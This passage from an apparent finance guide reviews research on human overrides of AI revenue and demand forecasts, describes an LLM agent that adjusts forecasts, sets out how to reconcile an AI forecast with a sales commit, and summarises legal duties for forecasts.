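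A minority of very bad increases caused most of the added error, although the median error on the forecasts people raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, since people estimating the effect of a promotion tend to share the enthusiasm of their colleagues in sales and marketing. They also checked whether forecasters had expected the right event too early, and found no sign of it. Of the increases people made in the period after a wrong-direction change, 43% were in the wrong direction again.

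Large changes to the AI's forecast probably help more than small ones because people need good evidence before they risk a large change. If a manager has only a rumour to go on, raising the forecast by $5 million instead of $1 million won't make it more accurate.

The retailer's results looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising MAPE from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were estimating how much stock would prevent shortages but calling the result a forecast. Finance teams can make the same mistake by adding a margin for safety or ambition to a revenue forecast and still calling it a forecast.

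### Stronger baselines, and profit as the measure

The software at those four companies was simple, and the 2006 paper describes its methods as far from best practice. Poor forecasts leave people more to correct, so the gains from overrides might shrink as models improve. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022, *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*) studied 30 million AI forecasts from 2019 at a large European retailer, one for each product, shop and day. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate, while the cuts were generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy. The size of an override alone is therefore not a reliable sign that it will help.

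Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. This weakens the usual defence of overrides, that people know things the model doesn't, since people may well know these things and still misjudge their effect.

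Two field experiments in car-parts retailing found opposite effects on profit. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides helped with products whose sales were still growing but hurt with mature and declining ones. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele found that letting merchants change the forecasts fed into an inventory algorithm raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

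The second experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. According to its *Web Appendix*, the 10% of products with the highest gross margins accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top 20% accounted for nearly all of it. Overrides reduced profit on some low-margin products. A finance team could likewise focus its review on the few customers or regions that make up most of its revenue.

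The two experiments' results may differ because the merchants in the second corrected a forecast and left the stocking decision to the algorithm, though neither experiment tested this explanation directly. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) similarly recommends, based on the first experiment, that companies collect the private information employees hold and feed it to the algorithm. The explanation suggests that a vice-president who doubts the 40% closing rate should ask for a new run at 35% instead of typing in a lower total.

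Kesavan and colleagues also explain why good information isn't enough. Let e be the baseline's error (forecast minus actual) and c the change a person makes. The new error is e + c, so:

change in squared error = c² + 2ec

The result is negative, meaning the forecast improves, only if the change c has the opposite sign to the baseline's error e and is less than twice its size. If the instrument maker's baseline is $98 million and revenue comes in at $96 million, a cut of $2 million removes the error. A cut of $4 million makes the forecast too low by as much as it was too high, and a larger cut makes it worse than the baseline, even though reducing the number was right.

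### How far the findings apply to company revenue

Nearly all this evidence comes from forecasts of unit sales for individual products, which companies make by the thousand. A revenue forecast combines many products, and people may discuss it for weeks. Its error is also smaller, perhaps 5% compared with perhaps 30% for a single product, so an override has less to correct.

In *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023) found in a retail field experiment that human intervention helped most when the forecast horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. Service contracts due over the next year might be a revenue equivalent of the long-horizon, low-uncertainty case, but none of these studies tested that.

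Optimism probably affects revenue forecasts too, but cuts aren't necessarily trustworthy, because bonuses can also reward a low forecast. In an American survey cited in the 2006 paper, 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low. A company therefore needs to measure its own increases and cuts separately before treating either with more suspicion.

### Forecast value added

The usual measure is forecast value added (FVA), which Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines as the change in a performance measure that a company can attribute to one step or participant. With forecast error as the measure:

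FVA of a step = error before the step − error after it

Suppose that before the instrument maker adopted the two-reviewer design, it let executives edit the forecast after the primary review. It kept every version and later compared each with actual revenue.

| Version | MAPE | FVA of the step |
|---|---|---|
| AI baseline | 5.0% | |
| After primary review | 4.6% | +0.4 points |
| After executive changes | 5.4% | −0.8 points |

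The primary reviewer improved the forecast, but the executives' changes then added twice as much error as the reviewer had removed. A company that stored only the final version would see a 5.4% error and might blame the model. A company with many layers of changes, as Microsoft once had, would need a separate row for each layer.

Gilliland also recommends starting with a naive forecast, such as a repeat of the last period's sales. For a seasonal business, the same quarter of the previous year may be a fairer comparison. If that forecast had missed by only 4.8%, the instrument maker's AI baseline would have an FVA of −0.2 points, and the primary reviewer's gain would partly reflect a weak model. At the consumer-goods company Newell Rubbermaid, statistical forecasts were five points better than naive ones, and overrides then made them two points worse.

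These differences can easily arise by chance. Let d be the average improvement and s its standard deviation, which measures how much the improvement varies from quarter to quarter. If quarters are independent, the number needed before an observed improvement is statistically significant at the 5% level is roughly:

n = (1.96 × s ÷ d)²

If s is 1.5 points, it would take about 54 quarters (more than 13 years) to detect the primary reviewer's gain of 0.4 points, and about 14 quarters (three and a half years) to detect the executives' loss of 0.8 points.

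Published simulations are even less encouraging. In *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, Ashley (2003) found that confirming a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically takes more than 100 observations. Reducing the error from 5.0% to 4.6% would lower squared error by about 15% if all the errors shrank in proportion. Even if the errors before and after review had a correlation of 0.9, Ashley's figures imply that about 80 quarters of data would be needed.

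Monthly and regional forecasts provide more data, but less information than the number of results suggests. Forty regions over 12 months give 480 results, yet one recession or wrong price assumption can affect all of them. For the company-wide forecast, a finance team will learn more in the first few years by examining each large override than by ranking people by their average FVA.

### Showing how the model works

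Software can influence how people override a forecast. Feddersen asked online workers in the United States to review 14-day sales forecasts for three Walmart food products. Most worked in management or sales or were students aiming for such roles, and 230 remained after exclusions. One group saw only the forecast. A second also saw its components, which were the general sales level and the effects of the weekday, the season and special events. A third could also edit those components. Participants could earn up to $1 per product by improving on the model.

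| | Forecast only | Components shown | Components editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Total change, as a share of the change needed for perfect accuracy | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error divided by the model's error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that ratio | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Showing the components reduced the amount of harmful change and made very bad results less common. People who could edit the components left more forecasts alone but made the most extreme changes when they intervened. Redrawing a weekly pattern alters many days at once, and some participants found the tools overwhelming.

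The three groups' average accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and all three did slightly worse than the model. Feddersen calls the set-up a worst case, because participants had no outside information and a bonus encouraged them to make changes. Those who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied. Transparency may also fail to help employees. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, by DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, compared an interpretable model with an opaque one at a large fashion company and concluded that the interpretable one may lead to worse decisions.

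The car-parts merchants did well when they changed an algorithm's inputs, but Feddersen's participants did badly when they changed a model's components. The merchants' knowledge of their trade may explain part of the difference. A sensible compromise is to show a finance reviewer the main drivers, let them propose one change at a time, and show its effect on the total before they accept it.

### Rules for an override

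The evidence supports a short set of rules. The limits and dates below are an illustration.

| Rule | The hospital group's order |
|---|---|
| Minimum size | $2 million, which could change hiring plans |
| Reason and source | Delivery postponed; customer's message of 20 June |
| Expiry date | 30 September, or when the sales system shows the new date |
| Baseline kept beside the override | $98 million and $96 million, both stored |
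| Later scoring | After the quarter closes, for accuracy and for the reason |

A minimum size for overrides saves time more reliably than it improves accuracy. SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast* (2015) calls a small change a waste of time if it won't alter any decision. But when the 2006 paper tested a ban on the smaller half of changes, the manufacturers' average error went up, partly because many small downward changes had been correct. The reviewer should combine related small changes, so that five lost orders worth $500,000 each become one $2.5 million override.

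Asking reviewers for a reason has better support. Feddersen cites an experiment in which people who had to give a reason, or explicitly request a change, made fewer harmful changes and still made the useful ones. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. The form for recording reasons should be short, because other research found that very restrictive software can lead people to make larger and more harmful changes.

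No study described here tested expiry dates for overrides. They are meant to prevent double counting. The hospital order requires an override that moves $2 million from July–September to October–December. Once a salesperson enters the new delivery date, the model will move the money itself, and an override still in force would move it again.

Keeping the baseline makes it possible to score the override. If revenue comes in at $95 million, the override reduced the error from $3 million to $1 million. The reviewer should still check what happened to the order. If it shipped in September and another customer cancelled, the forecast improved by luck. People respond to results they can understand. At Zara, clearer feedback on revenue led the managers who had overridden the tool most to follow it more often.

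A company that automatically corrects for optimism has to treat increases and cuts separately. In the 2006 paper's test on later data, halving every increase reduced the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 38.1%, but halving every cut raised it from 29.8% to 49.3%. Forecasters who know that finance will halve their increases may also double them first, so asking for a second source before accepting an increase is probably safer than halving it automatically.

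### Agents that make the adjustments themselves

Language-model agents can now make some of these adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model produces the first forecast, which the agent cannot alter. The agent looks up holidays, past sales and lessons from earlier forecasts, then edits a separate copy. Each edit must specify the dates it affects, the evidence for it and a confidence level. The agent is instructed not to make a change for an event that the first forecast already reflects.

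Liao and colleagues tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. These are the average percentage errors:

| Period in 2026 | Model alone | Prophet, a standard method given the holidays | With the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring Festival, 9 days | 263% | 156% | 33% |
| 1 February to 23 February | 131% | 83% | 22% |
| 31 December to 5 May | 38% | 27% | 19% |

The improvement around the holidays is large, but the model alone was easy to improve on because it had no holiday information. For the Spring Festival, the agent largely copied the previous year's daily sales. Liao and colleagues didn't test that simple rule by itself or compare the agent with human planners. Over the longest period, Prophet had a slightly lower average error in tickets.

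The agent also writes lessons for itself after seeing actual sales. In one ordinary week these lessons reduced its error from 8.0% to 5.2%, and in another they increased it from 12.4% to 13.2%. Two weeks are too few to judge whether the lessons help.

When the agent weighs evidence, it ranks lessons from past results first and the user's instructions last. A change supported only by a user's instruction gets a confidence of 0.3. This would make it harder for an executive to raise the forecast to match a target, but it would also give little weight to news from a head of sales who has just heard by phone that an order was cancelled.

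Adjustments that rest on sound evidence can still fail. *JudgeCast* (2026) describes three kinds of failure in another automated system, tested on data from the American electricity market PJM. Some changes went in the wrong direction. Others were unnecessary because the original forecast was already close, though nothing available at the time showed this. In the third kind, the forecast needed correcting first one way and then the other, but the system kept adjusting in the same direction. An agent could make that mistake with the hospital order by correctly cutting the July–September forecast and then cutting October–December too.

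A primary reviewer can catch that error by following the order into the next quarter. The reviewer has to check that the model hasn't already counted the event behind each change, in addition to the usual checks for weak sources and missing events. Unnecessary changes are harder to catch in advance, so finance should store both the model's original figure and the agent's version, and give the agent its own row in the FVA table. Liao and colleagues list user approval of high-impact changes as future work, so for now finance must decide which of the agent's changes need a signature.

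## When the AI forecast and the sales commit disagree: reconciling and escalating

A forecast can pass both reviews and still differ from the sales commit, the figure that sales leaders have promised to deliver. A second invented company makes packaging machines and is about twice the size of the instrument maker. In mid-November, its AI system forecasts revenue of $188 million for October through December, while the head of sales has committed to $203 million. Department heads want to know which figure to use for hiring and ordering parts.

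No published source sets out a full procedure for settling a disagreement between the AI forecast and the sales commit. The limits, deadlines and steps below are illustrations based on research into sales pay and forecasting.

### Why competent people arrive at different numbers

A forecast should fall in the middle of the likely results, but a sales leader can commit to a higher or lower figure while agreeing completely with finance about the quarter. Suppose a company expects $100 million, with a standard deviation of $5 million. A sales leader who wants to meet the commitment four times in five would commit to about $96 million. Another, who wants to stretch the team, might commit to $104 million and expect to reach it one time in five.

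Bonus plans can widen the gap between the sales commit and the AI forecast. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes a common plan in which managers get no bonus until they reach about 80% of their target. The bonus then grows until they reach about 120%, where it is capped. While the target is being negotiated, a manager gains by predicting low sales. At one large beverage company, a vice-president of sales insisted on a very low estimate for a holiday quarter to make it easy to beat. The operations staff believed the estimate, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product.

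Once the company has fixed the target, managers have a different reason to distort the figures. Those close to the target try to bring revenue forward, and those with no hope of reaching it gain by pushing revenue into the next year. Jensen's evidence is mostly cases like these, so it shows what such plans can lead to but not how often. Still, it suggests that finance shouldn't assume a commit is always too high. FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts' bias perception* likewise describes managers who hide a likely surplus early in the year to keep a buffer.

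The distortion can start with individual deals. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *On Machine Learning towards Predictive Sales Pipeline Analytics*, studied a Fortune 500 technology company whose salespeople rated their own deals. Some deliberately rated deals low so that colleagues wouldn't compete for the same customers. Others rated them high because their managers were pressing them for results.

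Sales managers have quotas too. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior* (Benson, 2013) used pay data from 244 companies to study sales managers who were close to meeting a personal quota. It estimates that the managers' own quotas explained 13–15% of the decisions to keep poor performers or adjust their quotas. The sales commit may therefore rest on quotas that managers set partly for their own benefit.

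People without a quota can also be too optimistic. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, collected sales forecasts from 6,594 mostly small American companies, nearly always from a founder or chief executive. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of actual revenue for the next quarter, and on average they were 16% too high. Offering up to $400 for an accurate forecast cut the average optimism by about three-quarters, which suggests the forecasters were aware of some of their bias. The improvement didn't last into later rounds.

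In that study, lasting differences between companies explained more than 30% of forecast errors among those that answered at least eight times. A finance team would therefore do better to learn each sales team's record than to take the same percentage off every commit.

### Paying for honest forecasts

Companies have tried to solve the problem through pay. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* calls a scheme that Gonik proposed in 1978 perhaps the best-known solution. It aims to get salespeople to reveal what they know about the market and still work hard. Each salesperson chooses a forecast, and the bonus depends on both that forecast and actual sales. With forecast F, actual sales A and rates chosen for illustration:

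bonus = 1% × F + 0.5% × (A − F), if sales reach the forecast

bonus = 1% × F − 1.5% × (F − A), if they fall short

Suppose a salesperson goes on to sell $10 million.

| Forecast | Bonus |
|---|---|
| $8 million | $90,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 |
| $12 million | $90,000 |

For any given level of sales, the bonus is highest when the forecast is accurate, and selling more always raises the bonus. At these rates, a salesperson who is unsure of the result does best by forecasting a figure that is equally likely to be too high or too low, which is close to what finance wants.

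A much simpler incentive had some success at PharmaCo, a European drug company given that name in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm* (Scheele, 2017). Its product managers earned bonuses for revenue and market share but nothing for accurate forecasts. High forecasts brought in more stock, which protected their sales. One demand manager, who turned the forecasts into stock plans, complained that the product managers "always plan with buffers in their forecasts."

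In one country, PharmaCo then tied 6% of the product managers' bonus to forecast accuracy. The whole bonus was 12% of salary, so less than 1% of salary depended on accuracy.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer products: forecasts above actual demand | 68.6% | 55.4% |
| Consumer products: forecast accuracy | 55.2% | 62.6% |
| Prescription medicines: forecasts above actual demand | 58.0% | 52.6% |
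| Prescription medicines: forecast accuracy | 71.0% | 72.2% |

An unbiased forecaster would be above actual demand about half the time. The pilot had no comparison group, and the bias had already begun to fall during the six months of planning before the new bonus started, so the attention may have mattered as much as the money. A head of product management told Scheele that having to answer to a superior for a missed accuracy target mattered most.

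In later laboratory experiments, penalties worked best when they were heavier for forecasting too high than too low, according to the University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy*. Such penalties suit a company like PharmaCo, where salespeople gain from extra stock. At the beverage company, they would probably have made the vice-president's estimate even lower.

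Jensen proposes paying managers the same amount for each extra dollar of sales, whatever the target. This removes their financial reason to argue for an easy target. It also removes the thresholds that reward them for timing sales.

Shifting deals between quarters can cost a company revenue. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a software vendor whose salespeople earned higher commission rates as they sold more. They timed their deals to earn the higher rates and offered much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal benefited them. The resulting mispricing cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. The packaging company's sales team could likewise reach $203 million by offering discounts to bring January's orders into December. The AI forecast would then look too low, although the company had cut prices to reach the higher figure.

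### How large a gap needs explaining

A change to the pay plan can take a year, and the packaging company's department heads need an answer this week. The company starts by checking whether a gap of $15 million is unusual. In the past, the commit has exceeded the AI forecast by $5 million on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million:

distance from normal = (current gap − average past gap) ÷ standard deviation of past gaps

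distance from normal = (15 − 5) ÷ 4 = 2.5

The company investigates any gap that is at least two standard deviations from normal, so this one triggers escalation.

A materiality threshold would be a poor trigger by itself because the usual gap exceeds it. The company sets its threshold at 2% of the forecast, about $3.8 million here. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about six quarters in ten would trigger an investigation.

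The test also catches some small gaps. If sales committed to $3 million less than the AI forecast, the gap would be two standard deviations below normal. Sales leaders who usually commit to more than the forecast may have heard bad news if they commit to less, so finance should call them.

A short history makes the test less reliable. If the company knew the true average and standard deviation, chance would produce a gap at least this unusual in about one quarter in 80. If it estimated them from only eight quarters, the figure is closer to one in 20. The test also doesn't flag a constant gap, even if the commit is $5 million too high every quarter, so finance should compare both numbers with actual revenue at least once a year.

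### Reconciling $188 million with $203 million

An FP&A analyst and a colleague from sales operations, the team that maintains the sales data, now break down the gap. They start with differences they can resolve by checking a document.

| | AI forecast | Sales commit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $188m | $203m | $15m |
| Add a deal signed after the data cut-off | $194m | $203m | $9m |
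| Remove bookings that won't be revenue this quarter | $194m | $200m | $6m |

The data cut-off was Friday evening. On Monday a regular customer signed a $6 million order for machines that the company has in stock and will deliver in December. The sales team had already counted the order in its commit but had not entered it in the sales system, so the AI forecast omitted it. Friar wants OpenAI's software to find missing commitments like this one.

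The analyst has to confirm that the order was missing from the forecast. If the model had already included it at a 50% chance of closing, the forecast would contain $3 million of it, and adding the full $6 million would count half the order twice. If the order was missing, the correction goes through as an override with a recorded reason and source.

The commit also includes $3 million of maintenance contracts that customers will sign in December for work next year. These are bookings, so they don't belong in a comparison of this quarter's revenue. Removing them lowers the commit to $200 million without changing what the sales team has promised to sell.

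The last $6 million is a difference of opinion. Four late-stage deals, worth $6 million each, could bring in $24 million this quarter. Sales assumes that 75% of that value will close, and the AI forecast assumes 50%:

$24 million × (75% − 50%) = $6 million

That is 3.1% of the corrected $194 million forecast, above the 2% materiality threshold. It is also close to the usual $5 million gap, but the two aren't comparable because the company calculated its past gaps before correcting for timing and bookings. The company uses the test for unusual gaps to decide when to investigate. After correcting the facts, analysts use the materiality threshold to determine whether an executive needs to decide.

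So the CFO gets one question: should the company plan on half or three-quarters of these deals closing by 31 December?

Past results help but don't settle the disagreement. Suppose 11 of the last 20 similar deals closed on time, which is 55%, with a 95% interval of about 34% to 74%. This record favours the AI forecast's assumption, but the sales team's falls only just outside the interval. The sales vice-president could reasonably argue that these four deals are better than average, and should be able to say what each customer has done that supports that view.

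The CFO shouldn't assume that the model knows better either. Rezazadeh (2020), in *A Generalized Flow for B2B Sales Predictive Modeling*, compared a model's predictions with salespeople's at a global consulting firm. Over three months and 846 deals, these were the results:

| | Model | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deals predicted correctly | 83% | 63% |
| Share of contract value predicted correctly | 75% | 77% |

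The model's lead on the number of deals is less impressive than it looks. Rezazadeh's figures imply that the firm won about 70% of these deals, so predicting a win every time would have beaten the salespeople. The salespeople also seem to have entered their estimates when they first recorded each deal, which may have put them at a disadvantage. They still did slightly better than the model by value, perhaps because they knew more about the largest deals. The packaging company's question is about four large deals, so the sales team's evidence deserves careful consideration.

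The $200 million commit is risky even if sales is right about the close rate. To reach it, the company needs at least three of the four deals to close. If the deals are independent, the chance of that is 74% at the sales team's rate and 31% at the model's. The CFO therefore keeps $194 million as the approved forecast and leaves the $200 million commit in place. Department heads plan their spending on $194 million, and the CFO will release more money once a third deal has closed.

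### Who decides, and by when

An escalation ladder sets the order in which people consider a disagreement. Without one, the head of sales might phone the chief executive on the first day, and the analysts might never check the facts.

| Step | Who | Deadline | Evidence they need | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FP&A analyst and sales operations | One working day | Signed orders, delivery dates, ledger records | Correct the facts in either number; keep both if the remaining gap is immaterial |
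| 2 | Vice-presidents of finance and sales | Two working days | Past closing rates; customer evidence for each large deal | Keep both numbers, adopt a range, change the forecast or change the commit |
| 3 | CFO and head of sales | One working day | One page with both numbers, one question and the decisions it affects | The same four outcomes |
| 4 | Chief executive | One working day | The same page, with a recommendation from each side | Which number, or what range, to use for each decision |

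At the packaging company, the two analysts finish on Tuesday, the vice-presidents fail to agree by Thursday evening, and the CFO decides on Friday. If people miss a deadline, the question automatically goes to the next level. The last approved forecast stays in use until the question is settled, so nobody can gain by delaying.

Keeping both numbers makes sense when the gap reflects ambition, as it does here. A range is better when the evidence doesn't favor either view. If one to three of the four deals close and the rest of the forecast is right, revenue will be $188–200 million. Finance should change the forecast only when it has new evidence about customers, products or data. The primary reviewer should make the change so that the secondary reviewer can still challenge it. Sales should change the commit when it contains a mistake or when sales leaders no longer expect to deliver it. If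 the company has issued guidance, the CFO also has to consider whether the gap bears on what investors have been told.

The chief executive has different options because the last step is deciding how much risk to take. Without changing the forecast, the chief executive might order enough parts for $200 million of sales, because leftover parts would still be useful in January, but hire only enough people for $194 million.

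The escalation process must also let people report bad news to those above them. Jensen cites a lawsuit in which a former Lucent vice-president, who had run North American sales, alleged that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned that the company's growth projections were too high. Under this procedure, anyone who disagrees at one step can add a short statement to the page, and nobody at the next step may edit that statement.

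No experiment found so far has tested an escalation ladder like this one. *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy* (Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım, 2011) points out that behavioural research on forecasting has mostly examined individuals, although companies usually rely on groups from several departments.

The closest field evidence comes from a consumer electronics company studied in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009). The paper distinguishes intentional bias, which comes from incentives and power, from unintentional bias, which comes from gaps in information and procedure. Oliva and Watson found that an independent group that managed the forecasting process, but didn't produce the forecast itself, could reduce political conflict enough for the process to improve. A company using the ladder could similarly ask someone outside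 both departments to track deadlines and keep records.

### Why splitting the difference is a poor default

The average of $188 million and $203 million is $195.5 million, which happens to be close to the corrected forecast. It gets there by adding half of each difference to the AI forecast:

| Difference | What the average adds | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| $6m deal that the customer has signed | $3m | $6m |
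| $3m of bookings for next year | $1.5m | Nothing |
| $6m dispute over closing rates | $3m | A decision by the CFO |

The average therefore leaves out half of a signed order and includes revenue that can't arrive this quarter. Those mistakes might not cancel out in another quarter.

Averaging works well when forecasters have the same information and their errors are random. When they know different things, averaging loses some of that knowledge, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Crowd Wiser* explains. Research on combining forecasts shows good results, but a sales commit is a promise, so averaging it with a forecast gives a number with no clear meaning. A fixed rule is also easy to exploit. A head of sales who knows the AI forecast is $188 million and wants the company to plan on $200 million can get that average by committing to $212 million.

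The company that Oliva and Watson studied did eventually average its forecasts, but only after its departments had shared their information. According to INSEAD Knowledge, sales, operations and finance put their data into a common folder, and each made its own forecast from it. The independent team then combined the three forecasts, giving more weight to departments that had been accurate in the past. Forecast accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, and inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million. The company changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much the weighted average contributed.

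Raising the AI forecast to match the sales commit is worse than averaging the two. The risk of a shortfall would remain and nobody would prepare for it, as when an analyst raises a forecast to meet a target. When finance later measured the forecast's accuracy, the result would also reflect the sales team's ambition.

People also stop using an official number they don't believe. At PharmaCo, supply managers weren't allowed to change the forecast. "The forecast is a holy thing. We cannot change it," one of them told Scheele. When they mistrusted the forecast, they and the demand managers changed the stock plans instead. The company then had a second forecast, which its official accuracy figures didn't cover.

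It is also a mistake to ignore the sales commit because it is biased. PharmaCo's forecasts for four example products were 16.2% too high on average, yet they still rose and fell with actual demand. They were informative, although an inflated forecast would contain no information in a simple economic model where everyone maximises their own pay. A sudden change in the gap between the commit and the AI forecast can therefore be a useful warning, even if the sales team always promises too much.

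### Objections to the procedure

Executives could receive too many escalations, especially if an AI system updates its forecast every day. A company that tested 40 regions each quarter with the two-deviation rule would flag about two of them by chance, and daily tests would flag far more. The company can limit this by running the test once per forecast cycle, on the frozen version that goes to reviewers, and by letting the analysts close every case that isn't material. Gartner's *AI Can Generate Forecasts Faster Than CFOs Can Act on Them* (2026) similarly recommends materiality thresholds, decision triggers, and deciding which changes require action and which only need monitoring, but it doesn't suggest specific limits. If the CFO gets more than one or two questions a quarter, the company should check whether its limits are too tight or its sales data are poor.

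Seeing the AI forecast first may also change what sales reports. If the head of sales sees $188 million before committing, they might submit $195 million instead of $203 million because the smaller gap would look normal and attract fewer questions. Finance might then not hear about the $6 million order or the four late-stage deals. To avoid this, sales can submit its commit before seeing the AI forecast, and the company can release both figures at the same time.

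Sales leaders should see the model's forecast after both figures are in, because salespeople can learn from data. When Bloom and colleagues showed business owners a dashboard of their recent revenue, the share of accurate forecasts rose by about two percentage points. After seeing the model's forecast, sales leaders may revise their commit, as long as the company keeps the original.

The most serious objection to comparing the two numbers is that they aren't independent, because much of the data behind the AI forecast is entered by salespeople. Kannan recommends checking near-term forecasts against the pipeline, which is often the most reliable short-term guide because sales teams actively manage it. But those teams can also distort it to their own advantage. Suppose a salesperson enters a $10 million deal that doesn't exist. The commit rises by $10 million, while the AI forecast, which assumes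 a 50% closing rate, rises by $5 million. The gap grows by only $5 million, so the test may miss the false entry even though both numbers are now too high.

Leaving out the most subjective data helps. Rezazadeh removed salespeople's own estimates of their chances before training the model. Yan and colleagues replaced ratings with facts about each deal and a log of how often the salesperson opened or updated its record, because bursts of this activity often came shortly before a win. But salespeople who know that the model uses this log can inflate their activity.

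*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) belongs to a field that studies how people change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm. Some of those changes are real improvements. A salesperson may win a deal by visiting the customer more often, but opening the deal's record more often changes only the forecast. Models should therefore rely where possible on customer actions, such as signing orders, paying deposits and confirming delivery dates.

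Some knowledge will never meet that standard. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Demand Forecasting*, describe a similar problem between companies in a supply chain, where one partner has market intelligence that no third party can verify. If a salesperson reports that a buyer sounded hesitant on the phone, finance can't check the claim, but it can record it, see what happens to the deal and learn how often that person's claims turn out to be right.

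Finance can also measure how much of the AI forecast depends on the sales team's data by running the model again with only past revenue, existing contracts and outside data. If that version produced $176 million, $12 million of the original $188 million would depend on the pipeline, and the primary reviewer would know how much to check against customers' documents. The second version will often be less accurate because it leaves out real deals, so the company should use it only as a check.

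Salespeople will also adapt to these rules. Oliva and Watson found that a system designed to deal with existing biases creates new ones. If the packaging company accepts a customer's letter of intent as evidence that a deal will close, its salespeople will probably ask for more letters, including from customers who have no firm plan to buy. Each year, finance should check whether deals with such letters closed on time more often than the rest, and stop accepting the letters if they didn't.

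## Who answers in law for a forecast

A company and its officers are legally responsible for an AI forecast, just as they would be for one from a spreadsheet, because an AI system cannot sign a report or pay a fine. For a company listed in the United States, the duties depend on whether managers use the forecast only for planning, accountants use it to value an item in the financial statements, or executives give it to investors.

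### Internal planning

American securities law doesn't regulate how a company checks a forecast it uses only for planning. If the instrument maker hires 12 engineers because of a bad forecast, it loses money but ordinarily hasn't broken a securities rule. Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care under state law, but courts rarely second-guess a business decision made honestly and with reasonable information.

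Delaware law, which governs many large companies because they are incorporated there, also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. The statute refers to people and does not mention software, so a board is probably safer relying on a forecast that a named finance manager has approved than on an AI agent's unreviewed figure. No court decision found so far addresses this.

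### Forecasts inside the financial statements

The rules are stricter when a forecast helps determine a figure in the accounts. One example is goodwill, the amount a company paid for another business above the value of its identifiable net assets. At least once a year, the company compares the fair value of the part of the business that holds the goodwill with its carrying amount, which is its value in the accounts. Fair value often comes from forecast cash flows. If these grow at a steady rate:

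fair value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

impairment loss = carrying amount − fair value, up to the amount of the goodwill

Suppose the instrument maker bought a rival that it now carries at $150 million, including $40 million of goodwill. With a 10% discount rate and 2% growth, a cash flow forecast of $12.8 million gives a fair value of $160 million, so there is no loss. An AI forecast of $11.6 million gives $145 million, and the company would have to record a $5 million loss. Fair value is what a buyer would pay, so finance also has to show that a buyer would accept the forecast's assumptions.

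A company with past losses can often use them to reduce future tax bills, and it records the expected saving as a deferred tax asset. It must reduce the asset by any part it will more likely than not fail to use. With $40 million of losses and a 25% tax rate, the full saving is $10 million. If its forecast shows only $24 million of taxable profit before the losses expire, the asset is worth $6 million.

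Management must also make the going-concern judgement, which is whether the company can pay its debts as they fall due in the year after it issues the accounts. The notes must disclose any substantial doubt about this. A slightly lower revenue forecast can matter a lot to the judgement if it means the company will break a condition of its bank loan during that year.

A company may have good reasons to use different forecasts for hiring and for goodwill, but it should be able to explain the difference to its auditor. Federal law bars officers from fraudulently misleading an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. Showing the auditor the $12.8 million forecast and hiding the $11.6 million one to avoid recording a loss could break that rule.

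### What the CFO certifies

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and CFO to sign a certification in every annual and quarterly report. According to the U.S. Code's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, they certify that:

- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make it misleading;
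- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results;
- they are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, and have evaluated whether they work;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by people with an important role in them.

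The CFO's certification covers the goodwill figure and the controls behind it. A CFO who doesn't know that an agent now supplies the cash flow forecast will struggle to certify those controls honestly. The certification doesn't guarantee that any forecast will come true, and it doesn't cover guidance that appears only in a press release or on a call.

The report must also discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue. If the approved forecast shows revenue falling steeply and the report mentions no such trend, the CFO needs a good explanation.

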